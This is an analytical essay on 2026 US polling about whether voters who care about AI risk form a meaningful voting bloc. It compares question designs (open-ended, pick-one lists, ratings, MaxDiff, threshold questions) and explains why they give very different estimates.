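# How large and how intense could an AI-risk voting constituency be?

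## What counts as an AI-risk voting constituency

An AI-risk voting constituency would be a body of voters who choose a candidate, or decide whether to vote at all, based on what candidates would do to limit the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI). Gun owners and opponents of abortion are older American constituencies of this kind. Whether AI has one became a practical question before the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, in which Americans elected a new House of Representatives and about a third of the Senate. GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that Leading the Future, a political group with backing from OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, had raised $125 million to use against candidates who favor regulation. A candidate facing that money would want to know how many votes support for regulation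 could win.

Polls from 2026 suggest very different sizes for an AI-risk constituency. In six of the seven months from January to July, fewer than 1% of American adults told Gallup (2026) that technology was the country's most important problem. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) reports that in NBC News's November exit poll, 56% of midterm voters said AI and data centers, the warehouses of computers that run AI, were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress.

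Both figures can be right because the polls asked different questions. Gallup's respondents had to name a problem unprompted, while NBC named the subject and asked for a rating, and voters could rate any number of other subjects just as highly. NBC also combined AI and data centers in one phrase, and many people dislike data centers for reasons that have little to do with AI. Neither question measured whether anyone voted differently because of AI, which is what a candidate needs to know.

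### From agreeing to voting

Polls about AI tend to conflate five things. Support is agreement with a policy once a pollster has described it. Concern is worry about AI. Salience is how readily an issue comes to mind when people think about politics. Issue importance is how much an issue matters to a person, whether or not it comes readily to mind. Effect on the vote is whether a person would have chosen differently, or stayed home, if the candidates had taken other positions on AI.

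Salience, or how often people think about an issue, is easy to confuse with importance, or how much the issue matters to them. Someone may think every day about a noisy dispute over a local building site without caring much about it. People can also care a great deal about nuclear war even if they go months without thinking about it.

A hypothetical retired bookkeeper in Ohio has voted Republican since the 1980s. When a pollster asks whether companies should have to test AI systems for danger before releasing them, she says yes. She worries about AI, mostly on behalf of her grandchildren. When asked an open question about what politicians should be dealing with, she brings up AI, because her town council has been arguing about a data center since the spring. She therefore meets the tests of support, concern and salience, but she would rank AI below immigration and taxes in importance. On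 election day she votes for the Republican candidate for Congress without knowing his position on AI, and would have done so whatever it was. Most polls on AI would count her in the worried majority, but no candidate would win or lose her vote over the issue.

Many voters in November were rather like her. Most Republicans opposed a new data center in their area and still voted mainly for Republican candidates, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). A post-election poll by Cygnal, a Republican research firm, found the same gap. Its founder, Brent Buchanan, described the results on a panel covered in Mills's *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (2026). AI came last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1%. But when Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on after the election, respondents put AI companies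 and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies. Respondents can endorse a crackdown without giving anything up, but when they vote they have to weigh AI against everything else they care about. The bookkeeper lacks intensity, meaning how much a person would give up for an issue, such as a preferred party, money, or time.

### Issue publics, single-issue voters and blocs

Political scientists use the term "issue public" for the minority of citizens who care strongly about one issue and follow it. The idea dates to a 1964 essay by Philip Converse. In *Issue Publics*, Ryan and Ehlinger (2023) proposed a new way to identify these groups and concluded that they exist but are "smaller and more particularistic" than scholars had presumed. They also argue that these groups therefore "hide in plain sight", which leads researchers to underrate the part that issues play in elections.

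A national average could hide an AI issue public. If 3% of voters care about AI more than almost anything else and the other 97% barely think about it, average concern will be low, and a poll of 1,000 people will include about thirty members of the group, too few to describe with any confidence. Yet 3% of voters can decide a close race. If everyone is mildly worried, on the other hand, average concern can look high even if there is no issue public. So neither Gallup's low figure nor the large majorities who say they are concerned can show whether an AI issue public exists.

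*Municipal Issue Publics*, by Vanhooren, Lucas and Breux, reports a 2025 survey of more than 6,000 Canadians in which 45% could name a specific municipal issue they cared deeply about. The researchers sorted the answers into 32 issue publics, or groups of people who care about the same issue, on subjects from housing and policing to snow removal. If the 45% divided evenly, each public would hold about 1.4% of respondents, though some are surely much larger than others. These figures don't transfer from Canadian city politics to a congressional election, but they suggest that caring deeply about some issue is fairly common, and that it is rarer for enough people to care about the same one.

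A single-issue voter goes further than a member of an issue public, choosing candidates by their position on one issue regardless of their other positions. In Verasight's *2025 APSA Omnibus Survey* (2025), 58% of respondents said they usually weigh several issues when they vote. Any single-issue voters must be among the other 42%, which also includes people who only sometimes focus on one key issue.

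An AI-risk voter here means someone whose vote or turnout would change with candidates' positions on limiting dangers from AI. They need not be a single-issue voter. Someone who is nearly indifferent between two candidates can qualify with quite modest feelings about AI, while a committed partisan with much stronger feelings might not.

AI-risk voters become a bloc when they are numerous, one-sided and recognisable enough for candidates to fear losing them. Size and intensity both matter, because candidates can ignore a large group that won't give up anything for its issue, or a fervent group of a few hundred people scattered over fifty states. Being one-sided and recognisable also matters, but gets less attention.

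Voters who want strict limits on AI and voters who want faster development cancel each other out, even if all of them call AI decisive. People who agree that AI is dangerous can also want quite different things done about it, and they need a way to tell which candidate is on their side. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) describes a scorecard that rated every member of Congress from 1 (AI skeptic) to 5 (AI booster). On data centers, Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97, but the two parties' averages were close on safety, jobs, regulation and national security. An opponent of data centers could therefore use the party label as a rough guide, while someone mainly worried about the safety of AI systems would have had to study individual candidates, which few voters do.

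The other condition is that members would otherwise have voted for the other side or not voted. CBS News found that most voters who opposed a local data center backed Democrats. This doesn't show that the issue lost Republicans votes, because 87% of Democrats in the same exit poll opposed a local data center, by Lundry's account, and most of them were never going to vote Republican. A voter who switches sides moves the margin by two votes, a supporter who stays home moves it by one, and a loyal partisan who votes as usual doesn't move it. Party primaries are different, because there a loyal partisan can back a different candidate without leaving the party. In principle, AI could lead voters in either party to switch. GZERO Media cites a poll in which 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life.

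Even a strong bloc may have little visible effect on election results, because candidates who fear it change their positions before anyone votes. Democrats who featured data centers in their advertising tended to do worse than Democrats who did not. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) attributes this to candidates in both parties turning against data centers, which left voters less to choose between. That explanation fits how blocs work, but the result is weak evidence that a bloc existed, because the advertising would also have failed if voters hadn't cared about data centers.

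Candidates' behavior is therefore an ambiguous clue. Andrew Mamo, a communications adviser to Democratic candidates who spoke on the same panel as Buchanan, noted that the Republican governor of Texas and the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania had both grown more skeptical of data centers as the election approached. Mills reports that Mamo read this as a sign of mounting public resistance but had not seen either governor's internal polling. The governors may have known something about their voters, or they may have been guessing.

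### Which dangers count

"AI" in a poll question can stand for at least four sets of worries, and they call for different policies.

The gravest risks are loss of control, in which AI systems act against human wishes and nobody can stop them, and catastrophe, in which they help someone cause deaths on a huge scale. Most proposed remedies are national, such as testing before release and an agency able to evaluate the systems. These dangers dominate expert argument about AI risk, but they were marginal in the conversations with voters that Mills describes. Voters had talked to Buchanan and Mamo about jobs, surveillance and a world changing too fast. Another panelist, the Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily, raised existential risk, the danger of human extinction or something comparable, and thought existing liability law was inadequate to it. These accounts come from a single panel, so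 they are weak evidence.

Jobs are a more familiar political subject. GZERO Media reports polls in which 63% of Americans expect AI to reduce overall employment, and young union members in Michigan told Mamo they feared for careers they were just starting. A third set of worries is about children and fraud, including chatbots that harm young users and faked voices like the one in the 2024 robocalls, which imitated President Biden and told people not to vote.

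People can oppose data centers over power bills, the environment or noise without having any opinion about AI, since a data center that streamed films would also use power and make noise. When the polling firm TrueDot.ai asked registered voters in October 2026 what worried them about data centers, 23% chose higher electricity bills, the top answer, and 15% chose harms from AI, the same share as strain on the power grid, according to Lundry. In August, researchers at the University of Massachusetts had asked 1,000 adults to explain their opposition to data centers in their own words. The researchers' article in Talking Points Memo, *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), reports that 28% of the answers concerned the environment and 15% concerned the quality of local life, including noise.

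The term "AI-risk voter" therefore has two senses. In the narrow sense, it means someone whose concern about catastrophic dangers from AI affects their vote. In the broad sense, the concern can be about any harm from AI, including a lost job or a higher power bill. A voter who abandons a candidate over a data center's effect on electricity prices is an AI-risk voter only in the broad sense.

The boundary is hard to draw in practice. Reason argues that polls understate the data center issue, because voters who resent paying for data centers through their electricity bills will name the cost of living as their top concern. That seems right, but a cheaper bill would satisfy many of those voters without any limit on AI. The more that opposition to data centers comes from electricity bills, the less it indicates concern about AI risk. Early in 2026, Noah Daponte-Smith, an analyst at the consultancy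 Eurasia Group, similarly told GZERO Media that he expected AI to be "background music" that amplified anxieties about the economy.

### How to read the polls

The size of a constituency depends partly on who is polled. Some polls cover all adults, including millions who will not vote, while others cover only registered voters or only likely voters. Pollsters identify likely voters by asking about past voting or present intentions, and must use their judgment about where to set the cutoff. In Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026), 74% said they were extremely likely to vote in the midterms and another 11% very likely, so a pollster could define the electorate as either 74% or 85% of the sample. An exit poll avoids this problem by surveying people who have voted. If concern about AI is concentrated among people who often skip elections, a smaller share of voters than of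 adults will be concerned.

How the pollster found the respondents also matters. In a probability sample, the pollster invites people at random. Gallup dials random telephone numbers. Other pollsters recruit a standing panel by random sampling and survey its members repeatedly. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 3,554 adults from such a panel in July. People sign themselves up for an opt-in panel, often for small rewards. Opt-in polls are cheap and can be good enough for broad questions, but they are risky for measuring rare answers. If 4% of respondents click at random on a yes-or-no question, they add about two points to "yes". Those two points hardly matter when the true figure is 60%, but they triple the total when it is 1%.

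The margin of error measures the uncertainty that comes from choosing a sample at random. For a simple random sample of n people, it is at most about 98/√n percentage points at the usual 95% confidence level, or 2.8 points for Gallup's 1,200 adults. Gallup states ±4 because it also allows for weighting, which adjusts the sample to resemble the population. Its July sample contained only 205 people aged 18 to 34, whose answers Gallup weighted to count as 311. This adds uncertainty because the result depends more on each of those people's answers.

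The stated margin of error is a maximum, which applies to answers near 50%. For an answer near 1%, the margin is under one point, so the true figure is unlikely to be as high as 5%. But a 1% result rests on about a dozen people, so moves between 1% and below 1% are weak evidence of a real change. The margin is larger for subgroups, at about seven points for those 205 young adults before weighting and closer to ten after.

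A poll's margin of error doesn't account for the wording of its questions. Lundry describes a split-sample experiment in which TrueDot gave random halves of a sample different versions of a question. When it asked one half how much candidates' positions on data centers had influenced their vote, 57% said "a lot" or "some". When it first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, 33% said yes. The 24-point difference is six times Gallup's margin of error.

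A sponsor's interests can also influence a poll's wording, its choice of topics and which results are publicized. The Alliance for American Manufacturing published Morning Consult's *Voter Attitudes on AI Headed into 2026* (2025), in which 73% of registered voters said data center projects should maximize job growth by using American-made materials. That figure may well be accurate, but it doesn't show whether those voters want the data centers. Climate Power, an advocacy group, promoted a Hart Research exit poll that gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on AI data centers among battleground voters, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center issue* (2026). OpenAI, which needs data centers, paid for the TrueDot survey, in which just 3% named them as the most important issue in their vote. Each result suits the organization behind it,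 but that doesn't show that the poll is wrong, and OpenAI also paid for the question that produced the 57%.

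## Where AI ranks among voters' priorities

When pollsters in 2026 made Americans name a single top issue, from under 0.5% to 3% chose AI. In a poll that let people name two, 6% did. When people rated issues one at a time, about a third put AI or data centers in a high category. Pollsters measure priorities with four kinds of question, and much of the gap comes from whether people have to choose between issues.

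### Open-ended questions

Gallup asks an open-ended question by telephone, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" People answer in their own words without seeing a list, so AI is counted only when someone thinks of it within a few seconds. They can give more than one answer, and the July answers add up to 133%. Even so, Gallup's category for the "advancement of computers/technology" drew less than 0.5% in every month from January to July except April, when it reached 1%. In July, that was fewer than six people out of 1,200.

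Many serious subjects score low on this question. In July, health care got 4%, education got 2%, abortion and the environment got 1% each, and guns and Social Security got less than 0.5% each. The largest categories were economic problems of all kinds and complaints about the government, at 28% each.

Social Security is the odd one here, since few members of Congress would dare to cut it. In *On the Salience of Political Issues* (2005), the political scientist Christopher Wlezien explained results like this by arguing that the "most important problem" question mixes up how much an issue matters to people with how bad things currently are. A worker may care about unemployment just as much in a boom as in a recession, but will probably name it only in the recession. Social Security checks arrive every month, so hardly anyone calls the program a problem, but millions of people would be furious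 if the checks stopped.

Wlezien's argument matters a lot for AI because the gravest dangers haven't happened yet. Someone who thinks AI could kill millions ten years from now can sensibly tell Gallup that inflation is the most important problem today. Gallup's question is therefore a poor measure of how much people care about a future catastrophe.

Replacing the word "problem" with "issue" doesn't seem to change people's answers much, according to a 2011 article by Jennings and Wlezien that compared the two wordings in British polls. But a question can also ask about something other than the state of the country. In Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 196 Politics July Survey* (2026), a random half of the sample, 1,793 adults, named the one issue they would most like their local candidates for Congress to talk about. Technology or AI got 2%, or roughly 36 people, level with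 crime and ahead of education and the environment, at 1% each.

Pew's 2% is at least three times Gallup's share for July, although Pew recorded only one issue per person. The two polls agree closely on some of the main subjects, with economic issues at 27% in Pew's and 28% in Gallup's, and health care at 4% in both. So the difference on technology probably isn't a general effect of Pew's method. The difference fits Wlezien's argument, because people can want to hear about something that isn't a problem yet. It may also come from how staff sorted the answers, since only Pew's category has "AI" in its name. Some people may also want candidates to talk about AI out of curiosity, which is a weak reason to change a vote.

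The sorting, which pollsters call coding, could hide some voters who are concerned about AI. Pollsters may put an answer about an employer replacing people with software under "jobs", and one about an electricity bill doubling since a data center opened under "cost of living". The jobs figures limit how large the first kind of error could be. In Gallup's polling, 1% of respondents named unemployment or jobs in July, and no more than 3% did at any point in 2026. In Pew's, 1% named jobs. Even if all of those people had been thinking of AI, its share would still have been in the low single digits.

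There is more room for error in the cost-of-living category, which drew 11% in Gallup's poll and 14% in Pew's. Most of these respondents were presumably thinking of groceries, rent and gasoline, and any who were thinking of data centers would be AI-risk voters only in the broad sense.

### Pick-one lists

A pick-one list names AI, so respondents don't have to remember it, but it also makes them choose between issues. Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026) had 1,012 likely voters pick the biggest issue facing the country from 16 named options, and then the second biggest. AI was the first choice of 1%, about ten people, and the first or second choice of 4%. The cost of living was the first choice of 29% and the first or second choice of 46%.

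Polls with other lists of issues gave similar results. In May, Navigator Research's *Congressional Battleground Issues Survey* (2026) asked 1,500 people in competitive House districts what Congress should make a top priority, and 1% of likely voters picked AI. In an NBC News poll in October, 3% picked AI data centers.

These first-choice figures are hardly higher than the open-ended ones, and two of the three are lower than Pew's. Even when AI was on the list, most people chose something else as more important, so forgetting to mention AI doesn't fully explain its low rank.

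An issue can rank low on a list of national problems and still have a voting bloc, so AI's 1% in Navigator's poll doesn't rule one out, but it isn't evidence of one either. Gun rights and abortion both have established constituencies, yet in Echelon's poll each was among the top two issues for just 2% of likely voters, half of AI's share. Housing got 1% in Navigator's poll, the same as AI. Gun owners also have organizations, a party that courts them and decades of elections in which candidates learned to fear them, and a list of national problems doesn't measure any of that.

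The issues a poll lists can greatly change its results. Pew tested this in July. Half of its sample answered the question about candidates in their own words. The other half, 1,761 people, chose from five named issues, which did not include AI, or typed in another.

| Issue candidates should talk about | Own words | From a list |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | 27% | 47% |
| Health care | 4% | 19% |
| Immigration | 7% | 14% |
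| Education | 1% | 5% |
| Technology or AI | 2% | not on the list |
| No answer or don't know | 27% | 2% |

Health care's share was almost five times as high with the list. Many of the extra answers probably came from people with no strong priority. As the last row shows, more than a quarter of people had nothing to say when Pew Research Center gave them a blank box, but nearly all of them would pick something from a list. Their picks go to the listed issues, and an issue left off the list gets almost no support. Respondents could have typed "AI" into the "other" box, but all the miscellaneous answers there came to only 3%.

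Some pollsters left AI out. Rasmussen Reports' *Questions* (2026) gave likely voters eight issues in February, including energy policy and climate change but not AI. Navigator has no result for AI in its four earlier surveys, from February 2025 to February 2026. When AI first appears in a poll, its share can only go up, so the new number isn't necessarily a trend.

An issue's share also depends on whether the poll splits it into several options. Echelon listed the cost of living, jobs and the economy, and taxes separately. Together they were the first choice of about 40%, close to the 47% who chose Pew's single option for the economy. AI gets about 1% even though its single option combines lost jobs, chatbots that harm children, power bills and human extinction. If a pollster split it into four, each would probably be too small to measure.

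### Rating issues one at a time

Ratings produce far higher numbers, because respondents can call as many issues important as they like. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) describes a survey of 1,119 adults from 8 to 12 October by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research center at the University of Chicago. In that survey, 35% said AI was among the most important issues in their vote, compared with 85% for the economy, 84% for the cost of living, 69% for health care and 64% for the war with Iran.

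Those five figures add up to 337%, so the average respondent rated more than three of the five issues "among the most important", which makes that category not very selective. Health care is a good benchmark because its real importance to people presumably doesn't change with the type of question.

| Type of question | AI or technology | Health care | Leading answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, most important problem (Gallup, July) | under 0.5% | 4% | Government and poor leadership, 28% |
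| Open-ended, what candidates should discuss (Pew Research Center, July) | 2% | 4% | Economy, 27% |
| Pick-one list, first choice (Echelon Insights, June) | 1% | 4% | Cost of living, 29% |
| Rating (AP-NORC, reported by EconoTimes, October) | 35% | 69% | Economy, 85% |

Health care rises from 4% to 69%, about seventeenfold. AI's rise from 1% or 2% to 35% is therefore mostly because respondents no longer had to choose between issues, which would raise the figure for any issue, and not because concern surged between July and October. AI's share relative to health care's is steadier, at about half in both the Pew and AP-NORC polls, though lower in the other two. If that ratio is roughly right, AI is a real but secondary concern for the public, which seems more plausible than taking either 35% or 0.5% literally.

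Gallup also asked voters to rate issues before the election. EconoTimes reports that in October, 30% of registered voters called data center construction extremely important to their vote for Congress, compared with 47% for the situation in Iran. Saad (2026), in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, lists the economy, health care and Iran as the leading issues in Gallup's survey. Khatib (2026), in *Key Issues Shaping American Voters’ Choices*, gives the same order and reports that 50% of registered voters called the economy extremely important and 50% said the same of health care.

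On those figures, data centers come surprisingly close to the top, at three-fifths of the economy's score, while AI scored only about two-fifths as high as the economy in the AP-NORC poll. The comparison is loose, since AP-NORC surveyed all adults and used a different scale, but it fits the earlier evidence that data centers trouble people for reasons other than AI. Kiley, Shepard and colleagues (2026), in *With Americans in a Sour Mood, Democratic Voters Are More Engaged*, found that 61% of voters dislike elected officials who support building data centers in their area, and 8% like them. Among Republican voters, 44% dislike such officials and 14% like them. Overall, about twice as many voters dislike these officials as call data centers extremely important, which is a stronger view than disliking a politician over them.

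The label used for importance can change an issue's rating by tens of points. In the survey by Kiley and colleagues, 84% of registered voters called the economy "very important" to their vote, while 50% called it "extremely important" in the survey Khatib describes. The surveys were only weeks apart, and opinion is unlikely to have shifted that much in October. Headline figures for AI need careful reading too, because a pollster can get a larger number by asking whether AI is "important" rather than "extremely important".

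Some people also rate issues as important more readily than others do. Saad notes that Democrats rated most issues as more important than Republicans did. Democrats were also more engaged than Republicans in 2026 by Kiley and colleagues' measures, so some of their concern about any one issue may reflect general enthusiasm about the election. Asking voters to choose a single issue corrects for this, because enthusiastic voters get only one choice, like everyone else.

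Ratings still capture lower-ranked concerns that the other designs miss. A voter with five serious concerns can't register the fifth on a pick-one list, but it could decide her vote if the candidates agreed on the first four. The 35% is therefore a useful rough estimate of how many people might be open to an argument about AI. Far more people like the idea of regulation. In a September Quinnipiac University poll, also reported by EconoTimes, 91% of adults said guardrails on AI were important and 86% supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development.

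### MaxDiff

MaxDiff, short for "maximum difference", is a compromise between lists and ratings. The respondent sees a short set of issues, picks the most important and often the least important, and then does the same with another set. Respondents can't call every issue important, but the pollster still learns about issues in the middle and at the bottom of the ranking.

To illustrate the scoring, suppose the hypothetical bookkeeper from Ohio ranks five issues in the order immigration, taxes, AI, crime, education. She sees all ten possible sets of three issues, and each issue appears in six of them. She picks AI as the most important issue when it appears with crime and education, as the least important when it appears with immigration and taxes, and as neither in the other four sets. A simple score for each issue subtracts its "least" picks from its "most" picks and divides by six, the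 number of times it appeared.

| Issue | Picked as most important | Picked as least important | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 6 | 0 | +1 |
| Taxes | 3 | 0 | +0.5 |
| AI | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Crime | 0 | 3 | −0.5 |
| Education | 0 | 6 | −1 |

Now suppose she would have put AI last before her town's argument over the data center. AI's score would have been −1, so it has since risen by half the length of the scale. A pick-one list would not have shown this change, because she would have picked immigration both times.

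Americans ranked AI 30th of 40 issues by importance to the country in Blue Rose Research's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026), but it was rising faster than any other issue the firm tracked. The Democratic polling firm presented the results in March. It used a method called MaxDiff, in which pollsters show each respondent a few small sets of issues and combine the answers with a statistical model.

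AI started low enough in the rankings that it could rise quickly, passing a dozen minor issues, without becoming many people's first choice. The MaxDiff result therefore doesn't conflict with the 1% that Echelon and Navigator found a few months later. But it suggests that those polls would be slow to show a change in the middle of people's rankings, where AI seems to have been moving.

A MaxDiff ranking is an average, so it can hide an issue public. AI could rank 30th because almost everyone puts it about there, or because a small group puts it first and most others put it near the bottom. The rank also depends on how finely the pollster divides the other subjects. A list with separate items for inflation, wages, rent and taxes has more items that could rank above AI than a list with one item for the economy.

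Blue Rose Research also compared worries about data centers in random pairs. Higher utility costs ranked first, winning 64% of their matchups, when an average worry would win half. That score is easy to misread as the share of Americans who named utility costs as their main objection.

### Crowding out by prices and war

All these designs except ratings make respondents choose among issues, and AI had strong competition in 2026. Energy prices in September were 20.4% higher than a year earlier, according to federal figures that Khatib cites, and the country was at war with Iran. One natural explanation for AI's low rank is that these problems displaced it. If so, AI should rise once they fade.

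Crowding out does happen. In Gallup's monthly series, war in the Middle East and fuel prices were both under 0.5% in February, but war rose to 8% in April and fuel prices to 4% in May. Over the same months, immigration fell from 20% to 8%. Americans' views on immigration probably didn't change that much by May, so some of them were presumably just thinking about something else.

But the war can't have pushed AI down the list, because technology was already under 0.5% in January and February, before the war and the jump in fuel prices. Technology was still under 0.5% in July, when the war was down to 3% and economic problems had fallen to 28% from 37% in May.

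A stronger version of the argument about everyday grievances is that they may always leave little room for a new issue. Complaints about the government never fell below 26% in those seven months, and economic problems never fell below 25%. But AI doesn't come out on top even when people can name several problems. In December 2025, before the war, AP-NORC (2025) asked 1,146 adults to name up to five problems that the government should work on in 2026, and the leading answers were economic issues, immigration, personal finance and health care.

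British polls provide a rough check on whether the pattern is peculiar to America. Since the 1970s, Ipsos has asked Britons an open question about the most important issues facing the country, while YouGov's tracker has them choose up to three from a list. In 2025 immigration, the economy and health were at or near the top of both, and AI was not among the leading answers. Only the Ipsos result is evidence of how AI ranks, because YouGov's list had no option for it. Britain had no midterm campaign or President Trump to absorb people's attention, so this result makes an explanation based on American politics less likely. Other issues could still have crowded out AI, because Britons also had high prices and a long argument over immigration to think about.

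### Expecting extinction without ranking AI

Most voters who think AI is likely to cause human extinction still do not rank it as an important issue, which suggests that AI's low ranking is not simply due to people thinking its dangers are minor. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters by The Argument, a political magazine, conducted between 29 May and 3 June. Of these voters, 27% said AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of voters thought extinction was likely and did not rank AI as an important issue.

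About 2% of voters (the 27% minus the 25%) both expected extinction and put AI in their top two. They were only about 7% of those who expected extinction. Among everyone else, between 5% and 6% put AI in their top two. Rounding in the published figures could erase this gap or more than double it, but the gap would still be small. Believing that AI will probably end humanity seems to have been only weakly related to treating AI as a priority.

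The subtraction also suggests that around two-thirds of the people who prioritize AI didn't say that extinction was likely. They may have been worried about jobs, children or electricity, or about disasters that would leave most of humanity alive. So even the few people who prioritize AI in polls shouldn't all be counted as AI-risk voters in the narrow sense.

"Don't care" in the title is too strong. Respondents could pick only two issues, and a person can worry about AI while finding rent and medical bills more pressing. But someone who really expected extinction soon, and thought Congress could prevent it, would struggle to justify any other top issue. Most of the 25% must therefore have thought that it was far off, or that politicians couldn't do much about it, or said "likely" without much conviction. The poll can't separate these explanations. The last one deserves more weight than it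 usually gets, because ticking "likely" in a survey takes no effort and the answer made so little difference to how people ranked issues.

Jain and a colleague, Kobe Yank-Jacobs, favor something like the first explanation. They argue that the danger stays theoretical as long as voters don't see its effects in their own lives, and that opinion could change quickly once they do. Jain compares this with abortion. Polls showed that overturning *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that protected abortion rights, was unpopular, but they gave little indication of how badly it would hurt Republicans in 2022 after the Supreme Court overturned it. Yank-Jacobs worries that it would take a crisis to shift voters on AI in the same way.

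As evidence, they note that voters opposed a ban on automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, which they describe as the two most exposed to AI. This is suggestive at best, because manufacturing workers were losing jobs to machines and foreign factories long before modern AI, and two industries are a small sample. The abortion comparison also has a gap. When *Roe* was overturned, voters knew which party had wanted that and could vote for the other one.

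*As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, 2026) found that 51% of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy, while 23% agreed with Republicans and 22% with Democrats. The next highest share for "neither" among the survey's twelve subjects was 33%, on the budget deficit. A voter who sees no difference between the parties on AI has little reason to think of it when a pollster asks about an election. The parties could also be staying vague on AI because so few voters bring it up.

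By the spring, few senior congressional staffers expected AI to be a top issue for voters. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked them to choose the three issues they thought would matter most to Americans in the midterms. Inflation and the cost of living were among the choices of 93% of staffers. Only 6% chose AI and data centers, which were combined into one option, with almost no difference between Democratic and Republican offices.

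## How many voters say AI would decide their vote

Abortion ranked below AI as a national priority in Echelon Insights' June 2026 poll, but 32% of registered voters told Gallup they would only vote for a candidate who shared their views on abortion (Brenan and Saad 2024, *Record Share of U.S. Electorate Is Pro-Choice and Voting on It*).

No pollster appears to have asked Americans whether AI would decide their vote. The polls that link AI to voting use softer wording, and between 46% and 81% of respondents gave the answer that favored regulation or a plan for it. Most of those people are probably not AI-risk voters, because they could express a preference without saying what they would give up for it.

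### From wanting a plan to changing a vote

The mildest survey question is whether candidates should address AI at all. Harbath, in *Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection*, describes a survey for the Rainey Center, a think tank, in which 81% of voters said it was essential or important for 2028 presidential candidates to have a clear plan to regulate AI and protect jobs. Nearly any candidate could satisfy these voters by publishing a plan, and the 81% could include people who mainly care about jobs or who want AI regulated only lightly.

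Asking voters to choose between two candidates is a somewhat harder test. The AI Policy Institute, a think tank that campaigns for government action against catastrophic risks from AI, polled 1,021 voters on 15 January 2024. In its *New Poll*, 76% preferred a candidate who supports regulating AI because its risks are so large, and 24% preferred one who wants a hands-off policy because the economic benefits are so significant. Even among Republicans, 71% chose the pro-regulation candidate.

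Those two shares add up to 100%, so respondents apparently couldn't say they were unsure. The question also gave the candidates no party, record or views on other issues, so a voter with a slight preference for regulation gives the same answer as one who would abandon her party for it.

In the same poll, the institute showed voters unattributed statements by politicians and asked whether each made them "more or less likely to support the candidate". Senator Ted Cruz's remarks dismissing concerns about AI did worst. Statements about responsible regulation by politicians from both parties did well. This is a fair test of which messages people like, but a real ballot would show Cruz's name and party, which most voters already have opinions about.

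The AI Policy Institute's more recent polls have mostly compared policies. Its *New Polling* covers battleground surveys from February 2026, in which 81% of voters in toss-up House districts wanted regulatory guardrails on AI and 8% wanted no regulation. *AI Toplines* (2026) gives similar figures, 78% and 8%, for 1,007 likely voters in June. The June questionnaire had no question about choosing a candidate, so it can't show how many of the 78% would base their vote on the issue.

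Demand Progress, a progressive advocacy group, surveyed 2,257 likely voters online on 24 and 25 November 2025, when Congress was considering a bill to stop states from passing their own AI laws. It asked whether they would be more or less likely to vote for their own member of Congress if that member supported such a bill. According to Demand Progress' *National AI Toplines* (2025), 46% said less likely, but only 24% said "much less likely". Another 30% said more likely, and 25% weren't sure.

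Demand Progress then told the Democrats in its sample that Donald Trump and some Republicans were the bill's main backers. Of these Democrats, 62% said they would be less likely to support a Democratic member who favored the bill, up from 47% on the earlier question. Some of the increase may come from the answer choices, which no longer distinguished "much" from "somewhat". But the bill was the same, so many Democrats were probably reacting to Trump's name.

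When Demand Progress asked these Democrats about a primary election, 50% said they would be more likely to back a challenger to such a member. The share giving the opposite answer rose from 15% to 28%. Support fell once respondents had to consider replacing someone from their own party. Being more likely to back a challenger is also a much weaker commitment than turning out to vote for one.

The Institute for Family Studies, another think tank, makes the boldest claim, which is that voters are willing to vote against candidates over AI. Toscano and Stone (2026) report this in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, for which they surveyed almost 6,200 people in six states, along with a national sample. This willingness is closer to what a candidate needs to know, but it still matters which candidate the voter has in mind, because a Democrat who would vote against a Republican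 over AI was probably going to vote against the Republican anyway.

| What voters said | Poll | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Essential or important that 2028 candidates have a clear AI plan | Harbath | 81% |
| Prefer a candidate who supports regulating AI | AI Policy Institute, January 2024 | 76% |
| Less likely to vote for a member who would block state AI laws | Demand Progress, November 2025 | 46% |
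| Less likely to support such a member (Democrats only, after a mention of Trump) | Demand Progress, November 2025 | 62% |
| More likely to back a primary challenger (same Democrats) | Demand Progress, November 2025 | 50% |
| Would only vote for a candidate who shares their views on AI | No known poll | – |

### The missing threshold question

A threshold question asks whether respondents would vote only for candidates who share their view on an issue. Gallup has used one on abortion since 1992. Respondents can say they would "only vote for a candidate who shares your views on abortion", that they would treat a candidate's position as one of many important factors, or that abortion is not a major issue for them. The middle option makes this a fairly strict test, because people can say they care about abortion without saying it would decide their vote. In May 2024, 45% of registered voters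 took the middle option and 19% said abortion was not a major issue.

Gallup (2017) asked 890 registered voters a similar question about gun control that October, days after a mass shooting in Las Vegas. Of these, 24% said they would only vote for a candidate who shared their views on guns, 61% called gun control one of many important factors, and 12% said it was not a major issue. The share who would only vote for a candidate who shared their views had been 11% in May 2000 and 26% in 2015 (Gallup's *Quarter of U.S. Voters Say Candidate Must Share View on Guns*). Guns had been a prominent issue for decades by 2000, so even a well-established cause can have only about one in ten voters who require a candidate to agree with them on it.

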